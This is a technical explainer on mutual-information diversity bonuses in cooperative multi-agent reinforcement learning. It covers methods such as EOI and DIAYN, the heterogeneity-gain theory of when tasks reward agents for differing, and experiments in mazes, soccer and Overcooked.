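# Mutual-information diversity bonuses in cooperative multi-agent learning, and when they harm teamwork

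## Why cooperating agents learn to behave alike, and what a diversity bonus adds

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as warehouse robots, units in a computer game or players in simulated football, learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. They often learn to behave much alike, even when they would do better by dividing the work. One remedy is a *diversity bonus*, an extra reward added to the task reward during training for behaviour that reveals which agent produced it. The methods covered here use mutual information, a quantity from information theory, to measure how much the behaviour reveals about the agent's identity.

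*The Emergence of Individuality* (Jiang and Lu, 2021) illustrates the problem with four agents that start at the centre of a small maze with four rooms and some dots of food. Each agent sees only the 5-by-5 block of cells around it, and at each step it moves one cell or eats a dot. The *team reward*, meaning the reward from the task itself, comes only at the end and equals the number of dots the team ate. After training with QMIX, a standard algorithm explained below, three of the four agents headed for the same room and competed for its food.

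Li, Wang and colleagues built a harsher version for *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The paths to the bottom, left, top and right rooms have lengths 4, 8, 12 and 8. Each room holds three dots, and no new ones appear until all four rooms are empty. The team loses 0.1 on every step when nobody eats, and an episode lasts 100 steps. A team that never leaves the bottom room scores at most −6.7, because it gains 3 from the dots and loses 9.7 over the other 97 steps.

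### Why the agents crowd together

Part of the problem is that all four agents share one reward. When one agent eats a dot, the other three get the same credit, including any that were only standing nearby. An agent therefore cannot tell from the reward whether its own presence made a difference.

Where the agents go then depends on early luck. An agent that picks among four directions at random has a 1 in 256 chance of walking straight down a four-cell path, and about a 1 in 17 million chance of walking straight up a twelve-cell one. (Real agents can wander and still arrive, so their odds are better, but the bottom room is still easier to reach.) The first food the team finds is therefore very likely to be in the bottom room. Learning reinforces the actions that led there, while the random moves that might have found another room become rarer. In Li and colleagues' runs, the share of random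 moves falls from 100% to 5% over the first 500,000 steps. Jiang and Lu likewise explain that once the agents know how to eat in the bottom room, they hardly explore the others.

*Parameter sharing*, a common design choice, can make this worse. All agents use one neural network, so each agent's experience trains all of them. But sharing can also raise returns. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, ran nine algorithms on 25 tasks with and without sharing. Average returns were higher with sharing in every environment except some simple matrix games. The differences in these averages were not statistically convincing, but the gain was large on some individual tasks, especially those with sparse rewards.

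When agents share one network, similar observations tend to produce similar actions. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this can greatly reduce the team's reward. In their example, an even number n of agents each pick 0 or 1, and the team gets a reward of 1 only if the first half all pick one number and the second half all pick the other. Agents with separate policies can get this reward every time. A shared policy gives every agent the same probability p of picking 1, so the team succeeds with probability 2·p^(n/2)·(1−p)^(n/2). This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2/2^n. The best shared policy therefore averages an eighth of the optimal reward with four agents and about 0.2% of it with ten.

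The usual fix is to give the network the agent's index, called its *agent identity*, as an extra input. In principle, a large network can then compute a different policy for each index, but in practice this helps less than one would hope. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, tried it on a game that rewards agents for choosing distinct actions. With 16 agents, separate networks averaged 0.64, a shared network 0.06, and a shared network with identities 0.13. They traced much of the failure to conflicting gradients. When two agents see similar things but need different actions, their updates pull the shared weights in opposite directions. A network that received the identity but no observations had almost no such conflict and scored higher.

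Giving each agent its own network does not always help, though. When Tessera and colleagues rewarded identical actions instead, the 16 separate networks averaged 0.07, while the shared network averaged a perfect 1.00. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) lists several compromises, such as sharing only some layers or masking different weights for each agent.

Network sharing can't fully explain why agents behave alike. In Jiang and Lu's maze, every agent had its own network, but three of them still ended up in the same room. A diversity bonus changes the reward rather than the network, so a designer can combine it with any of these architectures.

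### The task and the algorithms underneath

The standard formal model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world has a state s that agents need not observe fully. Each agent i chooses an action a_i based on its own history h_i of past observations and actions. The joint action a moves the world to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), yields one reward R(s, a) for the whole team, and gives each agent a new observation. The goal is to find a set of policies, one per agent, that maximises the expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2026) gives an example in which four agents, with four actions and five observations each, have roughly 2.6 × 10^23,517,968 joint deterministic policies over ten steps. Finding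 the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, which in effect means it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, so practical methods approximate.

Most cooperative multi-agent learning methods use *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions, and even the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato remarks that nobody seems to have defined the idea formally, and counts any information used in training as centralised if the agents will lack it when they act. This setup suits diversity bonuses well because the component that computes the bonus can compare agents during training, and the designer can discard it before the agents are deployed.

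*Value factorisation* is the main value-based version of this scheme. A Q-function estimates how much reward will follow from an action at a given history. A single Q-function for the team would have to cover every joint action, and four maze agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions. Factorisation learns one Q_i(h_i, a_i) per agent and combines them into a team value, Q_tot, for training. The simplest form, VDN, adds them up. QMIX feeds them through a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, so a higher Q_i never lowers Q_tot. With either method, each agent can pick its own best action, and together these actions maximise Q_tot.

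QPLEX keeps this agreement between individual and joint choices without QMIX's restriction on the shape of Q_tot. It splits each value into a part that does not depend on the action and an "advantage", which is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. In theory, it can represent every team value for which individual and joint choices agree. Amato points out that common implementations do not achieve this full range because they use the state where the theory requires the joint history.

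Training moves Q_tot(h, a) towards a target equal to the reward just received plus γ times the value of the team's best next action. The obvious way to include a diversity bonus is to add it to that reward. The algorithm to which the bonus is added is called the *backbone*, and the natural comparison is the same backbone without the bonus.

### Putting a number on difference

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a random variable X it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), in units called nats. Pick one of n agents at random, and the entropy of its identity is ln n. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

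I(id; x) = H(id) − H(id | x)

Here id is an agent's identity and x is some piece of its behaviour, such as a single observation or a whole *trajectory*, the sequence of the agent's observations and actions over an episode. Mutual information is symmetric, so H(id) − H(id | x) equals H(x) − H(x | id). Jiang and Lu start from the first form, and Li and colleagues start from the second.

Suppose there are two agents and two rooms, and let x be the room an agent enters. Before x is observed, H(id) = ln 2 = 0.693 nats. If both agents always choose the same room, x doesn't help identify the agent, so H(id | x) is still 0.693 and the mutual information is 0. If each agent always enters a room of its own, x identifies the agent, so H(id | x) is 0 and the mutual information is 0.693. If each agent enters its own room 90% of the time and the other's 10%, H(id | x) is 0.325 and the mutual information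 is 0.368.

A mutual-information bonus rewards consistent differences between particular agents, and it rewards coverage only to the extent that coverage follows from those differences. For example, the agents might always split up, with a coin toss before each episode deciding who goes where. They would cover both rooms every time, which is all the task requires, yet the mutual information between identity and room would be 0.

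### Why the bonus needs a learned predictor

The exact formula requires p(id | x), the true probability that a given agent produced x, for every x that can occur. In a tiny world, one can count what fraction of the occurrences of x came from agent 2, for example. Li and colleagues found this impractical for long episodes with continuous observations, where hardly any trajectory occurs twice. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), which trains a single agent to acquire distinguishable skills without any task reward, had the same problem. Its solution, now the common one, is to train a network q to estimate the probability.

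The guesses give a lower bound on the mutual information, and the proof is short. By definition,

I(id; x) = H(id) + E[ln p(id | x)]

Swap the true p for any predictor q, and the expectation changes by

E[ln p(id | x)] − E[ln q(id | x)] = E[KL(p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x))] ≥ 0

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two distributions and is never negative. Therefore

I(id; x) ≥ H(id) + E[ln q(id | x)]

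This is the Barber–Agakov bound of 2003. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) states that the bound falls below the true mutual information by exactly the average divergence, so a perfect predictor makes the bound exact. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied the bound to reinforcement learning and noted that one can estimate it from sampled experience, without knowing the environment's transition probabilities.

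In the example of two agents with a room each, the true mutual information is 0.693. A predictor that always answers fifty-fifty gives a bound of 0.693 + ln 0.5 = 0. One that puts 90% on the right agent gives 0.588, and one that puts 90% on the wrong agent gives −1.609, which is a valid lower bound but a useless one. The predictor therefore has to learn alongside the agents. It is trained as an ordinary classifier, with behaviour as the input and the agent's index as the label, and a lower classification loss means a tighter bound. Until the predictor catches up, agents that already differ receive a smaller bonus than the true mutual information would give them.

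Mutual information with agent identity is at most ln n for a team of n agents, or 1.386 nats for a team of four. This low ceiling mostly avoids two general problems with estimating mutual information. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found that existing variational lower bounds have high bias or high variance when the true value is large, and *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proved that no reliable lower bound from N samples can exceed the order of ln N. It is harder to determine whether a high value helps the team.

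### The general recipe

Nearly every method of this kind trains its agents on some version of

training reward = team reward + bonus weight × diversity bonus

Used directly, the bound would give agent i a bonus of ln q(i | x) + ln n, which is zero when the predictor assigns agent i the chance probability of 1/n and positive when it assigns a higher one. Jiang and Lu's EOI instead uses the predicted probability itself as the bonus, while Li and colleagues' CDS rewards distinctive actions and distinctive next observations. Both methods use small bonus weights, between 0.01 and 0.2.

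In the maze, the bonus gives agents a reason to separate before they have found any dots. Four agents in the bottom room look alike to the predictor, so they receive almost no bonus. If one strays down another corridor, the predictor learns to associate that corridor with it, and the agent starts to receive a small bonus for going there. With EOI's full bonus, Jiang and Lu's agents spread out over all four rooms.

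In that case the bonus and the task rewarded the same behavior, but adding them together doesn't guarantee this. Amato warns that intrinsic rewards, which include diversity bonuses, can make a team perform worse than the base method when they fit the task badly, and he advises trying a standard method first. When the bonus and the task reward conflict, the outcome depends on their relative sizes. Suppose food worth 1 to the team can be eaten only if both agents are in the same room, and let the bonus equal the mutual information between identity and room. The agents earn 1 and no bonus if they stay together, or 0.693 times the bonus weight and no food if they split up. If the bonus comes once per episode, splitting up earns more only when the weight exceeds 1.44. If it comes on each of 100 steps, a weight of 0.015 is enough to make the agents give up the food.

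## First decide whether the task rewards agents for differing

When agents split up, the team earns less reward in some tasks and more in others. A designer can often tell which kind of task it is from the reward function, before training.

Michael Amir, Matteo Bettini and Amanda Prorok turned this question into a formal test in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* They give each of N agents one unit of effort to spend on M tasks, and write r_ij for the effort that agent i puts into task j. Depending on the environment, effort might be a share of a budget or how close a robot has come to a goal. These values form a matrix A with a row for each agent and a column for each task.

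The team reward follows from this matrix in two steps. An *inner operator* T_j turns column j, which holds every agent's effort on task j, into a score for that task. An *outer operator* U then combines the M scores:

R(A) = U(T_1(a_1), …, T_M(a_M))

where a_j is column j. The order of the inputs makes no difference to either operator, and neither result may fall when an input rises.

The inner operator expresses how much help a task needs. If one agent is enough, as in a search for a lost object, the task's score is the maximum of the agents' efforts. If everyone must contribute, the score is the minimum, and if efforts pool, it is the sum or the mean. The outer operator expresses how much the tasks depend on each other. The team's score is that of its worst task under an outer minimum and that of its best task under an outer maximum.

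A team is homogeneous when all the rows are the same, for example when every agent puts 0.75 into task 1 and 0.25 into task 2. Let R_hom be the best reward such a team can get, and R_het the best reward when each agent may choose its own row. The *heterogeneity gain* is

ΔR = R_het − R_hom

It is never negative, because agents that are free to differ can also choose to be the same.

### Two agents and two tasks

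Suppose each task needs only one agent, but the team needs both tasks done. The inner operator is then max and the outer operator is min. If each agent takes a different task, both tasks score 1 and the reward is 1. If the agents are identical, each puts c into task 1 and 1 − c into task 2, so the tasks score c and 1 − c, and the reward is the smaller score, which is at most 1/2. The gain is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

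Now suppose both tasks need everyone, so the inner operator is min as well. If the agents take different tasks, each task has one agent contributing nothing, and the reward is 0. If both agents divide their effort equally, the reward is 1/2. No allocation does better, because a task's score can't exceed the first agent's effort on it, and that agent's two efforts add up to 1, so the smaller score is at most 1/2. The gain is therefore 0, and a bonus that made these agents specialise completely would reduce the team's reward from 1/2 to 0.

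The gain also depends on whether an agent can divide its effort among tasks. In each cell below, the first number is the gain when agents can do this, and the second is the gain when each agent must pick a single task.

| Outer operator | Inner min | Inner mean | Inner max |
|---|---|---|---|
| min | 0; 0 | 0; 0.5 | 0.5; 1 |
| mean | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0.5; 0.5 |
| max | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |

When each agent must pick one task, identical agents all pick the same one. With an outer min, the team then scores 0, which is why the top row has the largest gains.

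### How unevenness decides the gain

The general results depend on how unevenness in a list affects an operator's result. The lists (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same total, but the first is more uneven, because moving part of its larger entry to the smaller one produces the second. An operator is *Schur-convex* if making a list more uneven in this way never lowers the result, and *Schur-concave* if it never raises it. "Strictly" means that the result always changes, unless the new list is the old one in another order. Max is Schur-convex and min is Schur-concave. A plain sum is both, because unevenness doesn't affect it.

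Many operators apply a function g to each agent's effort and add up the results. Such an operator is Schur-convex if g is convex, so that an agent's second half-unit of effort on a task is worth more than its first. It is Schur-concave if g is concave, so that returns diminish.

Amir and colleagues proved three theorems, all for at least two agents and two tasks and for divisible effort.

The first gives conditions for a positive gain. Every inner operator must be strictly Schur-convex, and the outer result must rise whenever any task score rises. The gain is then positive unless every best homogeneous allocation sends all the agents to a single task, in which case it may be zero. The proof starts from a best homogeneous allocation that spreads effort over several tasks. It redistributes the effort so that agents concentrate on fewer tasks, while the total effort on each task stays the same.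 This makes the efforts within the tasks more uneven, which raises the task scores and therefore the team reward.

For example, suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. Let each task's score be the sum of the agents' squared efforts, and let the team reward be the sum of the square roots of the scores. If both agents divide their effort the same way, the team gets √2, or about 1.41, whatever the division. If each takes a different task, the team gets 2, a gain of about 0.59. If the team reward is instead the plain sum of the scores, the team gets 2 whether both agents choose task 1 or each takes a different task, so the gain is zero in this exceptional case.

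By the second theorem, the gain is zero for any outer operator if every inner operator is Schur-concave. The proof replaces each agent's row with the team's average row. Each task keeps the same total effort, now spread evenly across the agents, so no score falls and identical agents can match any mixed team.

The third theorem concerns rewards that favour one outstanding task over several moderate ones. If the outer operator is strictly Schur-convex, the gain is zero, provided that scores are never negative, a task without effort scores zero, and the scores always add up to the same total. The team then does best by putting the whole total on one task, which identical agents can do. The fixed total is a demanding condition that holds when the inner operator is the mean but not when it is the max. Under max, two agents who each split their effort evenly between two tasks can raise the total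 from 1 to 2 by each taking a different task.

None of the theorems covers the worked case with inner max and outer min, so we have to compute the 1/2 directly. The first theorem does not apply because an outer min does not rise when only the better of two scores rises.

### Applying the test to familiar games

In a team version of Colonel Blotto, a game used to model election campaigns, each colonel divides troops among several battlefields. The team wins a field if its combined force there exceeds the adversary's. Only the combined force matters, so the second theorem applies and the team gains nothing from colonels allocating troops differently. But if troops under different colonels fought less well together than the same number under one colonel, the inner operator would become strictly Schur-convex. The team would then gain from colonels concentrating their troops on different fields,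 unless its best plan was to send everyone to one field.

Level-based foraging, a common benchmark, also pools agents' strength, since agents on a grid collect an item when enough of them stand on its cell. But an agent can't stand on two cells at once, so it can't divide its effort between items. Suppose there are six equally strong agents and three items, each of which takes two agents to collect and is worth 2. Three pairs can collect everything in one step for a reward of 6, while six agents that all go to the same cell get 2. If each item took all six agents, they would gain nothing by splitting up.

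The four-room maze is close to the easiest version of this game, in which one agent is enough for each item, except that identical agents could empty the rooms one after another given enough time. The advantage of splitting up therefore depends on how long the corridors and the episode are, as well as on the two operators.

### Whether learning agents obtain the gain

The theorems concern the best possible allocations, which agents may not find in training. Amir and colleagues therefore trained teams with MAPPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, under rewards built from the operators in the table above. In each environment, they measured how much more reward a team with separate networks received than a team with one shared network. The results below are averages over six to nine training runs, and the units differ between rows.

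| Environment | Outer min, inner max | Outer mean, inner max | Pairs with a predicted gain of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, four agents and four tasks | 0.69 | 0.72 | −0.04 to 0.03 |
| Goal capture | 0.21 | 0.12 | −0.08 to 0.01 |
| Tag, two against two | 3.47 | 0.36 | −0.30 to 0.00 |
| Football | 1.76 | 1.18 | −0.08 to 0.01 |

In the matrix game, which adds nothing to the theory, agents choose their efforts once, without observing anything. The predicted gain is 0.75 for both positive pairs, and the trained teams came close to it. When each agent had to pick a single task, the learned gains matched the predictions exactly.

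In goal capture, agents move around a plane, and an agent's effort towards a goal is its relative closeness to that goal. When the reward used an inner max and an outer min, agents with separate networks went to different goals. Agents with a shared network both went to the midpoint between the goals, which is the best that identical agents can do.

The tag reward is sparser. It uses an inner max and an outer min, so the two chasers earn it only when they have caught both escapers, and the team with the shared network tended to pursue only one escaper. The 0.36 in the tag row means little because its standard deviation across runs was 1.44.

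In football, two learning agents faced a scripted defender. The reward combined an operator part, for attending to the ball and the opponent, with an ordinary part, for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping the defender away from it. The prediction still held, although it covered only part of the reward. This is encouraging for tasks that fit the theory imperfectly, but it is only one scenario, and the designers added the operator part themselves. The experiments in all four environments test whether agents find a gain built into the reward, so they can't show how often the reward for a practical task has this form.

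Learning can also hide how much a task rewards agents for differing. In a matrix game with eight agents and eight tasks, one reward required all the agents to pick the same task. The true gain from differing was therefore zero, yet separate networks finished 0.75 below the shared one on average, because eight independent learners need longer to agree. Longer training narrowed the gap towards zero.

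### Searching for rewards that favour difference

For environments too complicated to analyse, Amir and colleagues built a search algorithm called Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search, or HetGPS. It trains two teams in the same simulator, one with separate networks and one with a shared network, and measures the difference between their returns. It then adjusts the environment's parameters to increase this difference, using gradients backpropagated through the whole simulated episode. The teams keep training in the altered environment, and the cycle repeats. Reversing the adjustment finds environments in which identical agents are good enough.

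The parameters can be any feature of the environment that the simulator can differentiate with respect to. In the experiments, they were the operators. A *softmax* operator averages its inputs, weighting each input x in proportion to e^(t·x), so it is close to max when t is large and positive and close to min when t is large and negative. With two agents, two tasks, an inner t of 1 and an outer t of zero or below, the gain is at least e/(e + 1) − 1/2, or about 0.23. With an inner t of 5, the bound is 0.49.

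HetGPS found this pattern in goal capture without being given it. Even when the search started from the wrong side, with the inner setting at −5 and the outer at 5, the settings reached about 23 and −17 after 100 million training frames, averaged over three runs. This confirms the theory in an environment with movement, but only within a family of rewards where the theory had already identified the answer.

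A designer who only wants to diagnose a fixed task can skip the search and compare a shared network with separate ones. This check is reasonable if the designer allows for slow learning, which can lower the result.

### Why the gain disappears when agents see more

Richer observations can also reduce the advantage of giving agents separate networks. Amir and colleagues gave the agents in goal capture a sensor that detects other agents within a certain radius, which they increased in steps from 0 to 0.35. With inner max and outer min, the advantage of separate networks shrank as the radius grew and eventually vanished. Agents that shared a network could now see each other, so the network could learn to send them to different goals.

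The task still rewarded the agents for covering both goals, but they no longer needed separate networks to do it. When shared and separate networks perform equally well, either the task does not reward differences between agents or the shared network already produces them. Watching the agents usually shows which is true. If agents that share a network already divide the work, neither separate networks nor a diversity bonus will add much.

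### When the layout makes specialists useful

The environment's dynamics, as well as the reward function, can make it useful for agents to differ. Amir and colleagues list the effect of these dynamics as an open question, since agents may benefit from specialising simply because they get in each other's way. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, using Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup.

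They estimate how much faster the job would go if a second cook did all of it in parallel with the first. For each subtask i, let f_i be its share of the working time, and let s_i be 2 if two cooks can do it at once and 1 if they can't. The predicted speed-up is

S = 1 / Σ (f_i / s_i)

If two generalist cooks never block each other, the speedup S is 2, and each can make their own soup. If half the work happens at a single pot that only one cook can use at a time, S is 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or 1.33. When S is lower, a second generalist adds less, and it makes more sense for one cook to handle ingredients while the other fetches bowls and serves.

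Mieczkowski and colleagues measured specialisation by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often each cook performed each kind of action. For two agents with equal weights, this is the mutual information between agent identity and kind of action, in bits instead of nats. It is 0 when both cooks perform the same kinds of action in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no kind of action in common.

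Across 3,200 kitchens, the correlation between S and specialisation was −0.49. A classifier built on S sorted the kitchens into specialist and generalist with 74.2% accuracy, which sounds better than it is, because 74.9% of the teams were specialists anyway. In a smaller experiment that kept every kitchen at 5 by 5 cells, the correlation strengthened to −0.67 and accuracy rose to 90.9%, against 58% specialists. (The reported scores would fit a test set of only 11 cases with one error.)

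Teams specialised more in larger kitchens, even after the analysis controlled for bottlenecks. Mieczkowski and colleagues suspect that specialising is easier to learn when there is more to explore, and that agents sometimes settle on it where generalists would be faster. None of these agents received a diversity bonus, which would push a team that already specialises too much to specialise even more.

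### Soccer, foraging and a narrowing gap

The most extensive evidence that different behaviour can help comes from *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024). It measures diversity using SND, which is described in *System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2025). SND is the distance between the action distributions that two agents' policies produce for the same observation, averaged over observations and pairs of agents. It is 0 when all agents would respond identically. Most of the experiments fixed the team's SND instead of adding a diversity bonus. They did this with DiCo, a method that builds the chosen level of SND into the policies (*Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024). The study therefore tests whether differences help, and only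 indirectly whether rewarding agents for differing would help.

In soccer, the teams trained against scripted opponents that grew stronger over time. They received a reward of 100 for scoring a goal, a penalty of 100 for conceding one, and a smaller reward for moving the ball towards the opponents' end. Each setting had three training runs. In two-a-side matches, identical agents usually both chased the ball. Teams with the right amount of diversity learned to pass, with one player running towards the goal while the other brought the ball forward.

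But more diversity was not always better. When players could only push the ball, an SND of 0.2 worked best, and 0.1 and 0.5 both did worse. When they could also kick, the best level was 0.75. Teams with separate networks and no limit on diversity beat teams of identical players at two-a-side, but did worse than the best teams with controlled diversity. At five-a-side with kicking, the teams with no limit became extremely diverse and failed to learn the game. Bettini and colleagues attribute this to the fact that every player needs to dribble, and very different players each have to learn it from scratch instead of sharing what they learn.

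Five-a-side without kicking gave the clearest comparison. On a scale where 1 means always scoring and −1 means always conceding, teams with controlled diversity reached about 1, while teams of identical players averaged 0.75. One player in the diverse team became a goalkeeper. The best diverse team played the best identical-player team 10,000 times and won 50.6% of the matches, with the rest divided between draws and losses. That many matches leave little doubt about which of these two teams was stronger, but another pair of training runs might have produced a different margin.

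A variant with players of different sizes and speeds showed that observations can substitute for identity. A team that shared one policy and trained from a fixed formation learned to infer each player's job from its starting position. When the players lined up in random order, that team's players all behaved alike, while the diverse team kept its roles.

The foraging task was a version of Li and colleagues' four-room maze with the same corridor proportions. Agents saw only the 3-by-3 block of cells around them and did not know their own position, so in the corridors they all saw the same thing. Identical agents without an identity input could only go for the same food. Agents with the input did better, but they learned more slowly and ended with less food than teams held to a minimum level of diversity. Only the most diverse teams, with an SND of at least 2, found all four food sources, including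 the one at the end of the longest corridor. These results come from six training runs per setting.

In the last task, a large and a small agent joined by a rigid bar had to pass through two gaps in a wall. At first either agent fitted through either gap, and teams with and without shared networks both learned the task. At training iteration 100 one gap narrowed so that only the small agent fitted, and both teams' success rates fell to about half. Over the next 600 iterations, the team with separate networks learned to send the large agent to the large gap, while the team with a shared network never did. The narrowed gap later widened, and when it narrowed again at iteration 900, the team with separate networks handled the change at once.

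The agents in that experiment became different without any imposed diversity, because the task required it. The comparison also favoured separate networks, since the observations omitted the sizes of the agents and the gaps, so the shared network had no direct information about which agent was the large one. An identity input might have removed much of the difference in performance, but Bettini and colleagues tried one only in the foraging task.

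### Help while learning, even when the gain is zero

The heterogeneity gain compares the best rewards that two kinds of team could reach, but training may fall well short of both. In an experiment with two agents chasing a third, Bettini and colleagues found that agents with separate networks settled at an SND of 0.3 and earned little more than identical agents. Both kinds of team simply ran after the target. Fixing the SND at 0.6 almost doubled the reward, because the chasers learned to cut off escape routes. The unconstrained agents could have learned the same behaviour, but their training didn't lead them to it.

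The same thing could happen in a task with no gain. For example, four corridors might each end in a dispenser that rewards the team every time any agent visits, with the largest reward at the end of the longest corridor. The team does best when all the agents go there, so identical agents lose nothing and the gain is zero. Yet agents that start by trying different corridors will probably discover the best dispenser sooner than agents that follow each other into the nearest corridor. A bonus could speed up that search, but it would have to fade afterwards to avoid rewarding agents for staying away from the best corridor. The experiments in these studies don't test this possibility, because the tasks where diversity clearly raised the reward also had work to divide.

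## Rewarding agents for being recognisable from what they see

When a task does have work to divide, EOI (short for "the emergence of individuality") is about the simplest bonus a designer can try. During training, a classifier receives one observation at a time and guesses which agent made it. Each agent then earns the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. Jiang and Lu write the reward of agent i as

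r + α·p(i | o_i)

where r is the team reward, o_i is what the agent sees at that step, and α is the bonus weight. The bonus comes on every step and always lies between 0 and α.

### A loop that feeds on small differences

At each step, the training program stores every agent's observation with that agent's index. The classifier learns from random batches of these pairs by minimising −ln p(i | o_i), the usual cross-entropy loss.

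Suppose two agents can walk down a left or a right corridor. So far, agent 1 has made 60% of the observations in the left corridor, and agent 2 has made 60% of those in the right. A well-fitted classifier then gives agent 1 a probability of 0.6 for observations in the left corridor and 0.4 for those in the right, so agent 1 earns 0.2α more per step by going left, and agent 2 earns 0.2α more by going right. If this raises the shares to 80%, the difference grows to 0.6α, which pushes the agents further apart.

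But if the shares start at 50%, each agent gets a bonus of 0.5α in either corridor, so the bonus gives it no reason to prefer one. Agents that start with the same network weights are in roughly this position. Agents with different weights can end up there too, because the team reward may teach them all the same easy behaviour before the classifier has learned to tell them apart. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same "chicken and egg problem" for a single agent learning several skills. The agent relies on the classifier to make its skills diverse, but the classifier can't learn to tell the skills apart until they are diverse.

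### Two additions to the classifier's loss

Jiang and Lu's answer is to make the classifier more sensitive to small differences. They add two terms to its loss:

−ln p(i | o_t) + β₁·CE(p(· | o_t), p(· | o_t′)) + β₂·H(p(· | o_t))

Here o_t is agent i's current observation, o_t′ is one of its observations from the previous few steps (four in the experiments), CE is cross-entropy and H is entropy. The experiments used β₁ = 0.04 or 0.05 and β₂ = 0.05 or 0.1.

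Jiang and Lu call the β₁ term *positive distance*. It pulls the prediction for the current observation towards the prediction for the earlier one. If the classifier recognises an agent at one point in a corridor, it becomes more likely to recognise the agent a few steps further on. The idea comes from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for examples that belong together (positives) and different outputs for examples that don't (negatives). Jiang and Lu found negatives hard to define in this setting and left them out.

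The β₂ term is the *mutual information* regulariser. Every agent contributes the same number of observations, so H(id) is fixed, and raising the mutual information between identity and observation means lowering H(id | o). They do this by penalising uncertain predictions. With four agents, an even guess costs 1.386 nats of entropy, while a guess with 90% on one agent and the rest spread evenly costs 0.435. (Anyone coding this term should let the gradient flow through the whole entropy. The paper writes it as the cross-entropy of a prediction with itself, and if the code treats one of the two copies as a constant, the gradient is exactly zero.)

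This term acts on the classifier, while the true mutual information depends on where the agents go. A short calculation suggests that the term needs some initial difference between the agents, although Jiang and Lu say that it helps in theory even when the initial policies are identical. In the corridor example with β₂ = 0.1, ignoring positive distance, the term raises the best prediction for agent 1 on the left from 0.60 to about 0.61 when the split is 60/40, but leaves it at 0.50 when the split is exactly 50/50. The first difference presumably comes from chance, such as random exploration or the classifier's random starting weights, and the regulariser then exaggerates it.

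### How the payment relates to DIAYN and to mutual information

EOI looks a lot like DIAYN, the single-agent method in *Diversity is All You Need*, with agents in place of skills. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks a skill z at random and gives it to the policy as an input. A classifier q tries to infer the skill from each state s that the agent visits, and the agent earns

ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

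where p(z) is the chance of picking that skill. Without any task reward, a simulated robot called the half-cheetah learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips.

If we put the agent's identity in place of the skill, this becomes ln q(i | o) + ln n, and its average is the lower bound on mutual information from the first section. EOI leaves out the logarithm. For a team of four, the two payments compare as follows, before any weighting:

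| Probability given to the right agent | EOI's payment | Logarithmic payment, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −3.22 |
| 0.25 (chance) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.39 |

*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) provides a way to interpret the last column. The average logarithmic reward estimates the logarithm of the effective number of skills, or here, of distinguishable agents. An average of 0.69 nats corresponds to two agents, and 1.28 nats to 3.6.

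The biggest practical difference, shown at the top of the table, is that an agent that wanders into a teammate's usual territory can lose several nats in one step under the logarithmic reward, but never more than α under EOI. EOI therefore penalises an agent less for going to help a teammate.

The drawback is that EOI's average bonus doesn't track mutual information exactly. If four agents spend half of each episode together in a central room, where the classifier can't tell them apart, and the other half alone in separate rooms, their observations carry 0.693 nats about identity. A perfect classifier then gives them an average bonus of 0.625. If they instead spend the whole episode in two pairs, with a room for each pair, the mutual information is still 0.693 nats, but the average bonus is only 0.5.

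EOI also gives an agent a reward of α/n per step when the classifier can only guess its identity. This is harmless if every episode has the same length, but if agents can end an episode early, it gives them a small incentive to prolong it. DIAYN avoids the opposite problem by including a −ln p(z) term in its reward. Without it, the reward would never be positive, and the agent would do best by ending the episode as soon as possible. Subtracting α/n from EOI's reward would be a similar correction.

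A more serious problem with both methods is that agents can earn the bonus for trivial differences. *Diversity is All You Need* points out that two skills are distinguishable even if the states they visit differ only slightly. In the maze, one agent could stay near the left wall of the bottom room while another stays near the right wall. Their views would differ, so both would earn nearly the full bonus while competing for the same three dots.

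DIAYN counters this by also rewarding each skill for acting as randomly as possible. A skill that moves at random stays recognisable only if it is far from the others. The DIAYN paper proves that, in a grid world with two skills, splitting the cells evenly between them is optimal without this randomness term and close to optimal with it. But without the term, every arrangement that avoids overlap earns the same maximum, including one where each skill stands still in its own cell. EOI's bonus has no such term, so four agents standing still in places with different views would earn almost all of it without eating anything.

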